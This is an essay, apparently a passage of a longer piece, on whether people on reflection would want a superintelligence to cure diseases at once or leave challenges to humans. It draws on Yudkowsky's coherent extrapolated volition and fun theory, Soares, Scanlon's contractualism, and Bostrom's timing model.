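# Would people, on full reflection, want a superintelligence to leave them challenges or to relieve them at once?

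## What it means to ask what people would want on reflection

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. One well-known proposal is that such a system, if its builders could make it do what they intend, should follow the wishes people would have after learning more and thinking longer. The proposal leaves open how much the system would then do for them. Suppose the system can cure a disease today, but human researchers will find the cure in twenty years if the system withholds it. Curing the disease now is *fast help*, which means that the system removes a harm as soon as it safely can. Withholding the cure is *restraint*, which means that the system leaves undone something it could do, so that people can do it. The delay in this example makes nobody safer and adds only that the achievement belongs to the researchers.

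Most patients would presumably ask for the cure today, but this does not settle what they, or anyone else, would want on full reflection. Some writers believe that people would, on reflection, want a superintelligence to show a good deal of restraint. Their critics reply that these writers wrongly assume that everyone shares their love of difficulty.

### Fred and the two boxes

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), published by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay starts with an example in which a man named Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. A helper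 who knows where the diamond is does not help Fred by giving him box A.

To get from Fred's decision to his volition, the helper imagines a Fred who knows what is in the boxes and works out what that Fred would choose. More generally, a person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. An *idealization* is any procedure that starts from a person's actual wishes and derives what they would wish for under better conditions.

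Yudkowsky lists several things the helper might do next: tell Fred to ask for B, let him look inside, hand over B, destroy A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into A. The helper could also let Fred choose wrongly, so that he takes more care with future boxes. This last option is a small example of restraint. Even when nobody doubts that Fred wants the diamond, how much a helper should do for him is still an open question.

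The boxes are an easy case because learning about the diamond would barely change Fred. Yudkowsky's harder case makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, including on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different courses of education would lead him to write different code. Still, some of his existing wishes apply. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never heard of paperclips or the solar system. The choice about the cure seems to lie between these cases, because everyone has some idea of what illness is like but hardly anyone knows what it is like to live beside a machine that could solve every problem.

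### The four clauses

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on those extrapolated wishes on which humankind agrees. The word "coherent" often misleads people. The entry on the forum LessWrong includes Yudkowsky's clarification that it does not promise agreement; it limits the system to acting where agreement exists. The extrapolation itself has four clauses, which describe people as they would be if they:

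- *knew more*: Fred asks for box A, and would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was;
- *thought faster*: someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, and another week of thought would turn up a simpler way that they would prefer;
- *were more the people we wished we were*: Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified at the plan;
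- *had grown up farther together*: the extrapolated people live and argue with one another, where a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell might turn out quite differently.

The clauses do not obviously favor either answer about the cure. Fuller knowledge would include what twenty more years of the disease are like for the people who have it, and what becomes of people who no longer have any research to do. Many people wish they were kinder, and many wish they were more capable and self-reliant, so the clause about the people we wished we were could support either answer. Growing up together would at least expose researchers who enjoy the search to patients waiting for a cure.

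Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, later restated the idea in its entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The entry describes extrapolating an individual as adding knowledge, consideration of arguments, self-knowledge and self-control. It no longer includes growing up together. It recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal, and it recommends that their first system do a narrower task that removes the immediate danger.

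### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can go wrong, or at least become less trustworthy, and admits that these categories are makeshift. One is *spread*, which means unpredictability. A person might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute. A wish about the cure could also have spread, if the same person would come to value achievement after one series of arguments and friendships and ease after another.

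*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they did not get one. A person's wish about the cure could easily be muddled too, if they would resent the machine for taking the discovery away from humankind but blame it for every death if it waited.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree. At medium distance, they would need a long course of education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Fred's wish for box B is at short distance, while his wish not to kill Steve is at medium distance. If a patient asks for the cure today but their extrapolated wish is to wait twenty years, the distance is at least medium. The distance is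 probably shorter for a researcher who hoped to discover the cure but would give that up on reflection, since most medical researchers already want the disease gone.

Yudkowsky limits the distance over which a human helper may extrapolate a friend's wishes. The helper should not go past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such extrapolation and have an evolved tendency to interfere with others "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer. So a person who claims that patients would, on reflection, choose to wait may be right, but should not act on that claim over the patients' protests. Yudkowsky allows a superintelligence to extrapolate further, with different precautions.

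### Wanting the cure and wanting the work

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* in reply to people who worry that a life without problems would be a poor one. One commenter on the post separates problems that people tackle because they want the solution from problems that they tackle because they enjoy the solving. Cancer is the first kind. The commenter grants that medical researchers may be motivated by their own part in the effort, but says no sane person would refuse to push a button that eliminated cancer forever. A crossword is the second kind, since nobody is better off for being handed the answers.

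A superintelligence can't simply solve problems like cancer and leave people problems like crosswords, because part of the value of working on a problem comes from the importance of the solution. The commenter observes that a theoretical problem is more absorbing, and more rewarding in the end, when a civilization depends on the answer than when it is a trivial puzzle. A machine that takes over everything important will therefore leave people with work that is worth less to them. The commenter suggests immersive simulations of the search for a cancer cure, which would be enough only if people need to feel that something is at stake, whether or not it really is.

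Mathematicians have begun to find out which they need. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left a large stock of open problems, and AI systems have solved many of them since the start of 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two different responses. Noga Alon of Princeton, who solved a few dozen of the problems over his career, has stopped trying, because now that AI can solve them "there is no point anymore". Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his own time, carries on. He says people who like playing the piano do not hire a machine to play it better. But mathematics is more than a pastime for him. In 2024 he took six months' leave to finish some projects while he was still better than the machines and the results could be his. He also points out that the proofs he ends up writing are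 simpler and more general than the AI's, so his work still adds something.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, also raises the question of what counts as having a solution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and announced it in November 2026. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that it consists of 17 million lines of machine-checked code that no human has read through, and that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with such results, and argue that a proof ought to give people insight. These mathematicians wanted to know why the hypothesis is true, and so far they have learned only that it is. In medicine, a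 patient recovers whether or not anybody understands why the drug works. Biologists would have the same complaint as the mathematicians about a drug nobody understood, but the patient would have just as much reason to want it.

People who would never have done the work can care who does it, too. After OpenAI announced that its AI had solved another of the million-dollar problems, one reader who replied to Scientific American's *Does it change how you feel about a scientific discovery* could not decide whether to feel sad or happy. The reader was delighted that "we" had solved it but would have liked to see a human do it. One comment is weak evidence about people in general, but it clearly shows that someone can want a problem solved and also want a human to solve it.

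The two wants are hardest to separate in medicine and nursing. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, argues that a discovery matters for what it brings about. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he still relieved all that suffering. This suggests that the researchers in the opening example would lose less than they might think if the machine made the discovery first. But Lederman thinks service is different, because work that meets other people's significant needs is good in itself and can exist only while somebody has the need. A nurse who wants to go on being needed in this way wants something that requires patients, whereas a crossword solver can keep her puzzle without anyone else suffering. Lederman accepts that the end of such work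 would be a real loss, but he still finds it a strange narcissism to lament the end of disease because it removes one's chance to be a hero.

### What people want, would want, and would be better off with

Arguments about restraint often conflate what people want now, what they would want on reflection, and what would be good for them. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A would be a mistake: Fred would be happier with box B (his good), he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along (his present wish), and he would have chosen B had he known (his extrapolated wish). Because all of these reasons favor box B, it is easy to miss that they are different claims.

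Arbital gives the example of someone choosing a pizza who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could give this person the pizza they would pick if offered all three at once, the one they would enjoy most, or the one they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. These are all ways of giving the person what they want, but they could lead to three different pizzas. Enjoyment doesn't settle the matter, since giving vegetarians pepperoni would be unhelpful even if it would taste best to them.

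The researcher in the opening example could give a different answer to each question. She may now want to find the cure herself, but on reflection she may want the patients to have it today, even if she would be worse off because she lost her life's work. People's reflective wishes can concern others, so wanting fast help on reflection would not prove that fast help is good for everyone who wants it. Similarly, a finding that people are happier with demanding work would not prove that they would want a superintelligence to withhold a cure.

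Some philosophical theories close part of this gap by definition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* defines what is right, for a given speaker, as what the extrapolation of that speaker's mind would endorse. So if a trustworthy AI told someone that after enough thought they would not want to eat cows, they would have learned something about whether eating cows is right. According to the entry, ideal adviser theories, which appeal to the judgment of an idealized adviser, are among the most similar views. Philosophers have raised serious objections to this sort of idealization, and CEV as a goal for a machine does not depend on defining rightness this way. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a CEV has "no moral authority".

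### Whether anyone can predict the answer

Yudkowsky also warned against speculating about what CEV would produce, which both sides of this dispute do. He wrote that it would be "great fun, and useless, and distracting", since a designer's good intentions count for nothing until somebody has solved the technical problem of making an AI follow them. On the SL4 mailing list he set fees for arguing about CEV's output, payable to the Singularity Institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, and $1,000 for a pass valid until the Singularity, the arrival of superhuman AI. Anyone could point out a problem for free. The design itself gives another reason for caution. CEV is supposed to spare the programmers from having to know the answer, and programmers who had already settled on restraint, or on fast help, would be tempted to adjust the machine until it produced the answer they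 favored.

This is a warning about how to spend one's time and about the temptation to meddle. The question may still have an answer, and Yudkowsky guessed that people would want emergency first aid for civilization but would not want a machine to do humanity's work for it. A cure for a disease could fall under either description, though he made clear that he wanted aging to end.

Yudkowsky wants the machine to approximate an ideal experiment that would insert new knowledge into a person's mind, have them think for a year, and see what their opinions are after fifty years of growing up. Nobody can run this experiment, but people often go through weaker versions of it when they learn new facts, fall ill and recover, or lose their work or retire, and then look back with or without regret. How their wishes change is better evidence about extrapolated volition than a survey of present wishes,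 which supplies only the starting point. Yudkowsky expects extrapolated wishes to converge more often where the necessity is more obvious, and thinks that even crude guesses about present-day individuals might predict some aspects of the result. Evidence of this kind should therefore count most when the extrapolation is short, as with a person in pain who wants the pain to stop, and very little when the claim concerns what people would want after changing almost beyond recognition.

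The mathematicians Alon and van Doorn are a modest example. A few years ago, they could only guess how they would feel once a machine could solve the problems they worked on. Now they know, but learning the same fact has not made them agree. Both also chose hard problems long before any machine could solve them, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people who never wanted such problems would feel.

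## The case that reflection would favor leaving people challenges

The best-known case for restraint comes from a series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote around 2008 and 2009 on what he called *fun theory*, the study of what would make life worth living once a superintelligence had solved people's most pressing problems. Soares later restated the case more briefly. Neither of them sets it out as a formal argument, but it has roughly these steps:

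- People value steering their own lives, and not only the results they end up with.
- They would still value this if they knew more and had thought longer.
- Some kinds of help take the steering away, because the helper settles the outcome before the person acts.
- So people would, on reflection, want a superintelligence to withhold help of those kinds.

For the conclusion to follow, the argument must also assume that steering one's own life is worth more than whatever the help would bring. A woman with cancer may value steering her own life and still care much more about surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares think the assumption is true of some help and plainly false of the rest, so their position is narrower than it first sounds.

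### Steering and being steered

Yudkowsky's main essay on the subject, *Free to Optimize*, starts from *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. The usual rationale is that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict what the courts will do. Later judges know more than earlier ones, and a judge who always did whatever seemed best might do more good in each case, but nobody could plan around her decisions.

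A person steers their life, in Yudkowsky's sense, when they push the future toward what they prefer, with some understanding of how their actions lead to the results. A helper pushes the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers have limited power, so they leave the person plenty to do, but a superintelligence might be powerful enough to leave them nothing.

He insists that people want to run their own lives, not merely to believe that they do, just as someone who wants a lover does not want a puppet that they mistake for one. Similarly, a runner wants real opponents and a real chance of losing, and she wants to win by running, not by pressing a button.

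People plausibly want to settle the outcome of a race or a love affair themselves, but this is much less plausible for a blocked drain, which they are happy to leave to a plumber. Yudkowsky's evidence that the preference is widespread is also weak. He mentions a remark in a book on the evolution of morality that organisms, other things being equal, would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them, but he could not trace the claim and warns that it may be bogus. The safest conclusion is that nearly everyone wants to control some things themselves, but people differ in which things and how much control they want.

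### The missing $250

To show how help can take away people's control over how their lives turn out, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You earned 99.975 percent of the money, but your work arguably made no difference to how much you ended up with, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million.

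It helps to compare this AI with two others, one that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do and one that gives you $250 whatever you do. Suppose that you earn nothing if you don't work:

| What the AI gives you | Total if you work | Total if you do nothing | What your work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever brings you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
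| $250 regardless | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |

If you work, the AI that always gives you a million dollars gives you four thousand times as much as the one that tops you up. It still leaves you more in control, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer.

If you work, the AI that tops you up and the AI that always gives $250 do exactly the same thing, yet only the first has taken anything from you. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that a helpful AI would then have to worry about how it decided what to do for you, as well as what it does. He answers that people sometimes do care how an outcome comes about, and that an AI has to respect this even when it is inconvenient. Two commenters on *Free to Optimize* together offer a simpler answer, that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, and whether the outcome would have changed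 in proportion.

This seems right, and it matters for the dispute about relief because most relief resembles the flat million. A cure for malaria does not vary with what a child would otherwise have achieved. Whether she passes her exams still depends on whether she studies, probably more so than when she was missing school with a fever. Help takes away people's control over their results when it tracks those results and makes up the difference, which has little to do with how soon the help comes or how large it is. The exception is the researchers who were looking for the cure, since its discovery no longer depends on them.

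Yudkowsky also worries that a superintelligence could leave outcomes up to people and still sap their motivation, if they knew it would step in whenever things went badly. Some children of very rich parents never do much because a hundred million dollars in a trust fund means they don't need to. The superintelligence could lie about whether it would step in, but people who want to steer their own lives don't want to be fooled about it. It could also alter people so that they kept trying, but Yudkowsky would rather change their environment before altering their minds. He grants that not every overhelped child turns out badly and that genes make some of the difference.

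*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which discusses AI systems in general, argues that people learn and practice different things when an AI is around, so each system partly shapes the skills that the next one encounters. Measures of how well a person and an AI perform together miss this slow change. The paper recommends tools that widen people's options over tools that make decisions for them. That is a good reason to be careful about which decisions people hand over, but hardly a reason to keep a disease, because nobody needs to practice living with one.

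### Rules instead of rescues

Yudkowsky's own proposal is a world with better rules, in which nobody manages individual lives. He observes that people pray to gods but don't pray for gravity to ignore their airplanes, because they understand that gravity has no exceptions. Instead, they learn how it works and design their airplanes around it. A superintelligence could give people kinder rules that are just as stable, then leave them to make what they can of the world.

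Yudkowsky had guessed at something similar in his 2004 essay on CEV, where he suggested that humankind's extrapolated volition should choose a small set of background rules and not optimize every detail of people's lives. The rules would resemble laws of nature more than legislation, and people could learn all of them in a reasonable time. His example of an existing rule is that people age, weaken, slowly lose neurons and die, which he calls the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer.

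Yudkowsky also said that these were guesses and did not belong in the AI's initial design. They would make the design more complex and more prone to mistakes, and would be harder to remove than to add. They are also unnecessary, because an AI that can work out what people want should be able to work out whether they want rules like these. People might not want to live under such a system. So if he is wrong that people would want restraint, an AI that correctly followed his design would not hold back.

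The rules themselves are harder to specify. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, Yudkowsky suggests a world where mistakes have proportionate penalties. Someone who touches a hot stove might get a painful blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they glanced away for two seconds. A simple rule, such as making spinal cords grow back, could do some of this. But a rule that softened all and only the disproportionate accidents would have to depend on what each person was doing and how careless they had been. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* suspects that the rules people want are complicated enough to need something intelligent to apply them. In that case, an intelligence would still be meddling in people's lives, though discreetly.

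### The second month

Even if all this is right about help, people might stop caring about steering once they had thought it over or tried the alternative. Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking they would still care is an example in *31 Laws of Fun*, which advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has lived there for a while. A tired, poor peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but "two months later it might not be so much fun".

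The peasant's first reaction is a poor guide to his extrapolated volition because he has no idea what it is like to have nothing to do. After two months of rest, he knows more. If he is bored by then, he has learned that he wants something to do, which is different from wanting to go back to the fields or wishing he had never rested. He may have needed those two months before anything more demanding than rest could appeal to him. It seems sensible to let him rest at once and have something interesting ready for afterward. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, since he wants to clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges.

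The economist John Maynard Keynes describes a similar figure in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), collected in *Essays in Persuasion*. An old charwoman wrote an epitaph for herself that asks her friends not to weep, since she is "going to do nothing for ever and ever". Keynes predicts that within a century growth will largely free people from want and leave them with the problem of how to fill their time. He remarks that people who sweat for their daily bread long for leisure "until they get it".

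The charwoman Keynes quotes was only looking forward to leisure. For evidence about people who had it, he turns to the wives of the well-to-do, who no longer needed to cook, clean and mend but could not find anything more amusing to do. But many employers at the time refused to hire married women, so it is hard to tell whether these wives missed having necessary work or just lacked alternatives. Keynes also did not conclude that people should stay poor, because he expected them to get better at using their freedom with experience. He thought three-hour shifts might tide them over in the meantime.

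In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about instantly. He recalls in his autobiography that he realized he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. He was depressed for months. His question is close to the one about superintelligence, and he had devoted his life to the reforms, so his answer deserves some weight. But when he asked it, he was already in what he calls a dull state of nerves and could hardly enjoy anything.

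The rest of Mill's story gives less support to the case for restraint. He came to worry that everyone shared his trouble. If the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, pleasures might stop being pleasures without struggle and privation to keep them up. Wordsworth's poems answered this worry by giving him a joy that had no connection with struggle and that any improvement in people's condition would make richer. He concluded that people could be happy after the great evils were gone, without needing new ones.

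All three cases are evidence against permanent idleness as people first imagine it, but they are much weaker evidence that people want difficulty, as opposed to company, beauty or something to look forward to. Yudkowsky considers a life of passive bliss and admits that "it's human nature" does not justify rejecting it. His remaining reason is that he does not want to become a more passive kind of thing, however happy. Critics such as the LessWrong writer Alicorn doubt that his preference is evidence of what everyone else wants.

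### Why difficulty might be worth having

Two philosophers have argued that difficulty makes some activities better. If they are right, people who knew more might come to see this, and the wish for challenge would be more than a matter of taste.

Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), holds that an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about some product. She understands difficulty in terms of effort, so tying a pair of shoes could be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke but not for most people. The product need not be worth anything. She thinks achievements are good because they exercise capacities central to being human, including the will, which people exercise by trying hard. This is encouraging for mathematicians like van Doorn, whose proof was just as hard for him even if an AI could have found it in an afternoon.

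Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* (2006) builds on Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers want the ball in the hole, but they accept rules that forbid the easy ways of getting it there because they want the activity those rules make possible. Hurka argues that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself. Players who choose a game because it is difficult get a further good, since they are choosing a good activity for what makes it good. Suits had imagined a utopia where people have everything they need at the push of a button, and thought they would spend their time playing games. Hurka is more cautious about how games rank among other goods, because reaching a goal that matters has a value that getting a ball into a hole does not.

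Both accounts support the wish for challenge, though people can recognize that something is good without wanting much of it for themselves. The accounts give weaker support for having a superintelligence leave important problems to people. If an achievement can be valuable even when its product is worthless, a superintelligence can cure every disease and still leave people as many difficult things to do as they like, provided that challenges they invent for themselves are good enough. Someone who thinks invented challenges aren't good enough must believe that the importance of the goal adds something. But a cure is important because sick people need it, and a researcher who values her work for that reason has the same reason to want them to have it sooner.

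### What the defenders would not withhold

Yudkowsky agrees about the cure. In *Free to Optimize* he writes that he would not care how cancer was cured, or whether he or the AI did it, "just so long as it ended up cured". Elsewhere he imagines someone who spends twenty years working toward a cure, learning new skills and making friends, until an alien superintelligence offers one for thirty dollars. He says that person should shut up and take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun to be had in solving the problem.

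Yudkowsky also accepts in *31 Laws of Fun* that a truly good world "will run low on victims to be rescued", so altruists there will have to care about other things, such as friends, truth and common projects. He would therefore give up the kind of work that Lederman's nurse wants to keep. He describes two possible reforms to pain, one that ends only pointless and unendurable pain and another that ends all pain. He rejects the second for fiction, because a story needs something to go wrong, but leaves open which would be better in reality.

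Soares makes similar concessions in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* He tells people who find a problem-free life unappealing that they are completely right, and that an AI that gave everyone everything they asked for could drain the joy from life. He guesses that a good future has real decisions with real consequences, including chances to fail. But he thinks it would probably also end a lot of senseless death, bad things happening to good people for no reason, and brief lapses of judgment ruining lives. He considers all of this a long-term goal and, as the Arbital entry on CEV also recommends, wants the first powerful AIs to do something much narrower.

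Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably both release the cure in the opening example today. Yudkowsky mostly wants the machine to avoid other kinds of intervention. *31 Laws of Fun* warns against choreographing people's lives, supplying them with artificially perfect partners, giving them buttons that do things they don't understand, and telling them truths they have not yet worked out for themselves. Yudkowsky adds that a way around a challenge can spoil it even for people who refuse to use it. By these standards, a superintelligence might publish a cure at once and keep quiet about a theorem with no practical use.

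Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky offers a rule for the many harms that fall between the blister and the wheelchair. Soares wants consequences to be real but not horrific, and it is unclear whether he would count a bankruptcy, a divorce, or ten years spent on a novel that nobody will publish as horrific. Someone could accept everything the two say about cancer and still object that their approach would leave people with far too much ordinary misery.

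### Disagreements among the defenders

People who favor restraint also disagree about how a superintelligence should practice it. One commenter on *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* suggests that it should think like a game developer. It would learn how much difficulty each person wants, then adjust the world so that people reach their goals after the amount of effort that leaves them satisfied. This looks like a subtler version of the AI that tops up your earnings. The effort is real, but the superintelligence has decided in advance how much will be enough. A student would reasonably feel cheated if she found out that her exam got easier whenever she was about to give up.

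Some AI safety researchers with conservative views have gone further than Yudkowsky since August 2025, and think he underrates limits, pain and conflict. When parents refuse to let a teenager stay out late, the teenager is hurt, but also learns that somebody cares enough to set a limit. In the same way, these researchers argue, disputes between people with different values are part of what gives life meaning. They want AI to help communities keep their norms and manage their disagreements rather than eliminate them. In their view, a machine that found out what everyone would agree on and brought it about might destroy something valuable even if it got the answer right.

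This claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's, since it could count against help that people would want on full reflection. It is also hard to limit to superintelligence. Courts, elections and mediators all resolve conflicts that people could have fought out for themselves, and hardly anyone thinks this makes life less meaningful. And if people would, on reflection, rather settle a quarrel themselves, a machine that followed their extrapolated volition would let them.

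The conservatives make the same exception for disease as everyone else. They think fighting it is worthwhile and want to celebrate each victory, but they worry about what people will have left to do after the last one. They compare giving the future to an AI with letting a chess engine finish your game, which may be the best way to win but means you are no longer playing. The comparison suits the long run, when little depends on whether a person or an AI solves the next problem, but not disease, where a patient's health or life is at stake.

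## The case that reflection would favor fast help

Yudkowsky and Soares would both release the cure for a disease such as cancer today, so they already agree with people who favor fast help on that point. The harder question is how much else a superintelligence should relieve without waiting for people to manage it themselves. Chronic pain, debt and exhausting work make people miserable, but people sometimes take pride in overcoming them. There are good reasons to think that people would, on reflection, want many of these problems gone too, though some reasons apply to more of the problems than others do.

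### Strong wishes and urgent needs

A mountaineer may want to reach an unclimbed summit as badly as a patient with kidney stones wants the pain to stop. In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) argues that wanting these things equally would not give them equal claims on other people's help. He imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god (a passage quoted by the policy writer Matt Bruenig). The man may have some claim on strangers for help with the monument, but it is weaker than his claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if he cares about both equally and both would require the same sacrifice from the strangers.

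Most wishes for challenge look more like the wish for a monument than the need for food. Even if a researcher longs to discover a cure as much as a patient longs to have it, the patient has the stronger claim. But the urgency of a claim depends on how serious the harm is, so relief is not always more urgent than challenge. If sparing one person a few mild headaches required ending another person's vocation, the vocation would plausibly come first.

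Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, separates how well a life goes for the person living it from the standards people use to decide what they owe one another. One such standard is John Rawls's list of primary goods, which includes income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect. Another is Amartya Sen's, which looks at what people are able to do, such as enjoy good health and take part in social life. Two people can be equal by these standards even if one is much happier and more successful, because the standards cover only what social institutions are responsible for.

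A superintelligence could take responsibility for the same things, making sure that everyone was healthy, fed and free, and leaving success to them. This would settle some of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The superintelligence would rescue a bankrupt who could no longer feed his family, but it would not find a publisher for a novel that nobody wants to read. How it would respond to a divorce is less clear.

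A defender of restraint can reply that Scanlon is discussing what people may claim from others, while the dispute is about what they would want. Yudkowsky proposed giving extrapolated wishes more weight when people hold them with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might then block a weak, confused one among 60 percent. By this standard, the wish of a man who would starve for his monument would count heavily. Urgency would affect the result only if people came to care about it themselves. Scanlon thinks people's intuitions already favor urgency, but he concedes that the reasons for judging claims by anything other than preferences seem inconclusive and possibly circular.

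Bruenig objects to Scanlon's example for another reason. He regards cash transfers as income that belongs to the recipient, and he thinks that if building monuments is a bad use of money, the rich should not be allowed to do it either. Someone could similarly argue that if a superintelligence's benefits belong to everyone, a person who prefers a hard life does not have to prove that his wish is urgent. This seems right, but it only lets a patient refuse the cure for himself, not for other patients.

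Scanlon's later lecture contains a better reply in defense of restraint. Suppose someone has good reason to become an artist or a labor organizer, even though it will leave her worse off, and she cannot do it without her friends' help. Scanlon thinks her friends may have reason to help her. A superintelligence that cared about people might likewise support what they are trying to do, and not just make them comfortable.

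But in another of Scanlon's examples, someone is working to stop Venice from collapsing, for the city's sake and not her own. A rich benefactor who wanted to do something *for her* might contribute to her campaign so that it succeeds. She would presumably be just as glad if he saved the city outright, and gladder if that were quicker. So a machine that set out to give people successful lives could have more reason for restraint than one that did what they wanted. When people are working for something outside themselves, as most medical researchers are, their own wishes are a reason for fast help, unlike those of the mountaineer, who wants to do the climbing.

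### The patients pay

When a superintelligence leaves a curable disease for humans to cure, the patients suffer from the disease while the researchers get the meaningful work. This differs from mountaineering, where the person who gets frostbite also gets to enjoy the view.

Scanlon's best-known theory, *contractualism*, explains why this might be wrong. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on how the person's objection compares with others' objections to the alternatives. A patient could object to restraint because she would lose twenty years of health, or her life, while a researcher could object to fast help because he would lose his project. His loss is real, but it would be very hard to tell the patient that it outweighs hers.

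Millions of people besides the researchers could take pride in living in a civilization that cures its own diseases. Scanlon has a well-known case against adding up benefits like these, which an essay on the site Politika retells. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him even if it has to interrupt the broadcast, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much as Jones, and the number of viewers makes no difference. Someone who adds up small benefits could conclude that enough public pride outweighs a rare disease, but they would also have to accept that, with enough viewers, the station should leave Jones where he is.

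Scanlon (2025) still finds it appealing that morality is centrally about whether people can justify their actions to others, but he says in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that developing a specific moral theory from this idea may well have been a mistake. The argument about patients relies on the idea, not on his theory. Someone who thinks a superintelligence should withhold a cure ought to have a justification to offer the people who would have taken it.

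Those who favor leaving people challenges could perhaps say that everyone took the same chance. Before people know who will fall ill, each of them might prefer a world where humans do their own medical research, even at a slightly higher risk of dying young. People accept such a risk to have cars, which kill some of them every year. Philosophers dispute how contractualism should treat risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism has a section on the question.

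I find this the most promising defense of restraint toward disease, but it covers few actual cases.

Driving is useful to nearly everyone, but most people would only watch the researchers at work. People who are already ill when the superintelligence arrives never had the chance to accept the risk, and neither did children who inherit a disease. The superintelligence may also be able to predict who will fall ill, and it would then be choosing to let particular people suffer.

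A compromise may give the researchers part of what they want. The machine could provide a drug without explaining how it works, so that the patients recover and the biologists still have a puzzle. The biologists would lose only the race to save lives, during which patients would have stayed ill. One commenter on *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* is confident that the world could manage without a few researchers' satisfaction and the accompanying Nobel Prize.

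The argument is much weaker when the person who struggles is also the one who gains. A novelist who spends ten years on a book might be glad, on reflection, that nobody wrote it for her, and then the superintelligence could justify to her its decision not to help. But few troubles affect only the person who wants to overcome them. If a man wants to get out of debt by his own efforts, his children go without things in the meantime.

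### What a delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to measure what people alive now lose by waiting for superintelligence. The paper is about when to build one, not how it should behave afterward. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and could die from having it or from putting it off.

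Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching now raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97 percent. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that could double the years they have left, and he does not suggest that they should accept such a gamble. In his later models, people can wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous.

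Suppose that the risk is 50 percent today and that each year of research reduces it by a tenth. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterward (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105). In Bostrom's model, it is worth waiting until the risk has dropped to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*) = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 0.19.

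Launching a superintelligence at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting a little over nine years raises it to about 910. If people wait any longer, the deaths in the meantime outweigh the benefit of the extra safety.

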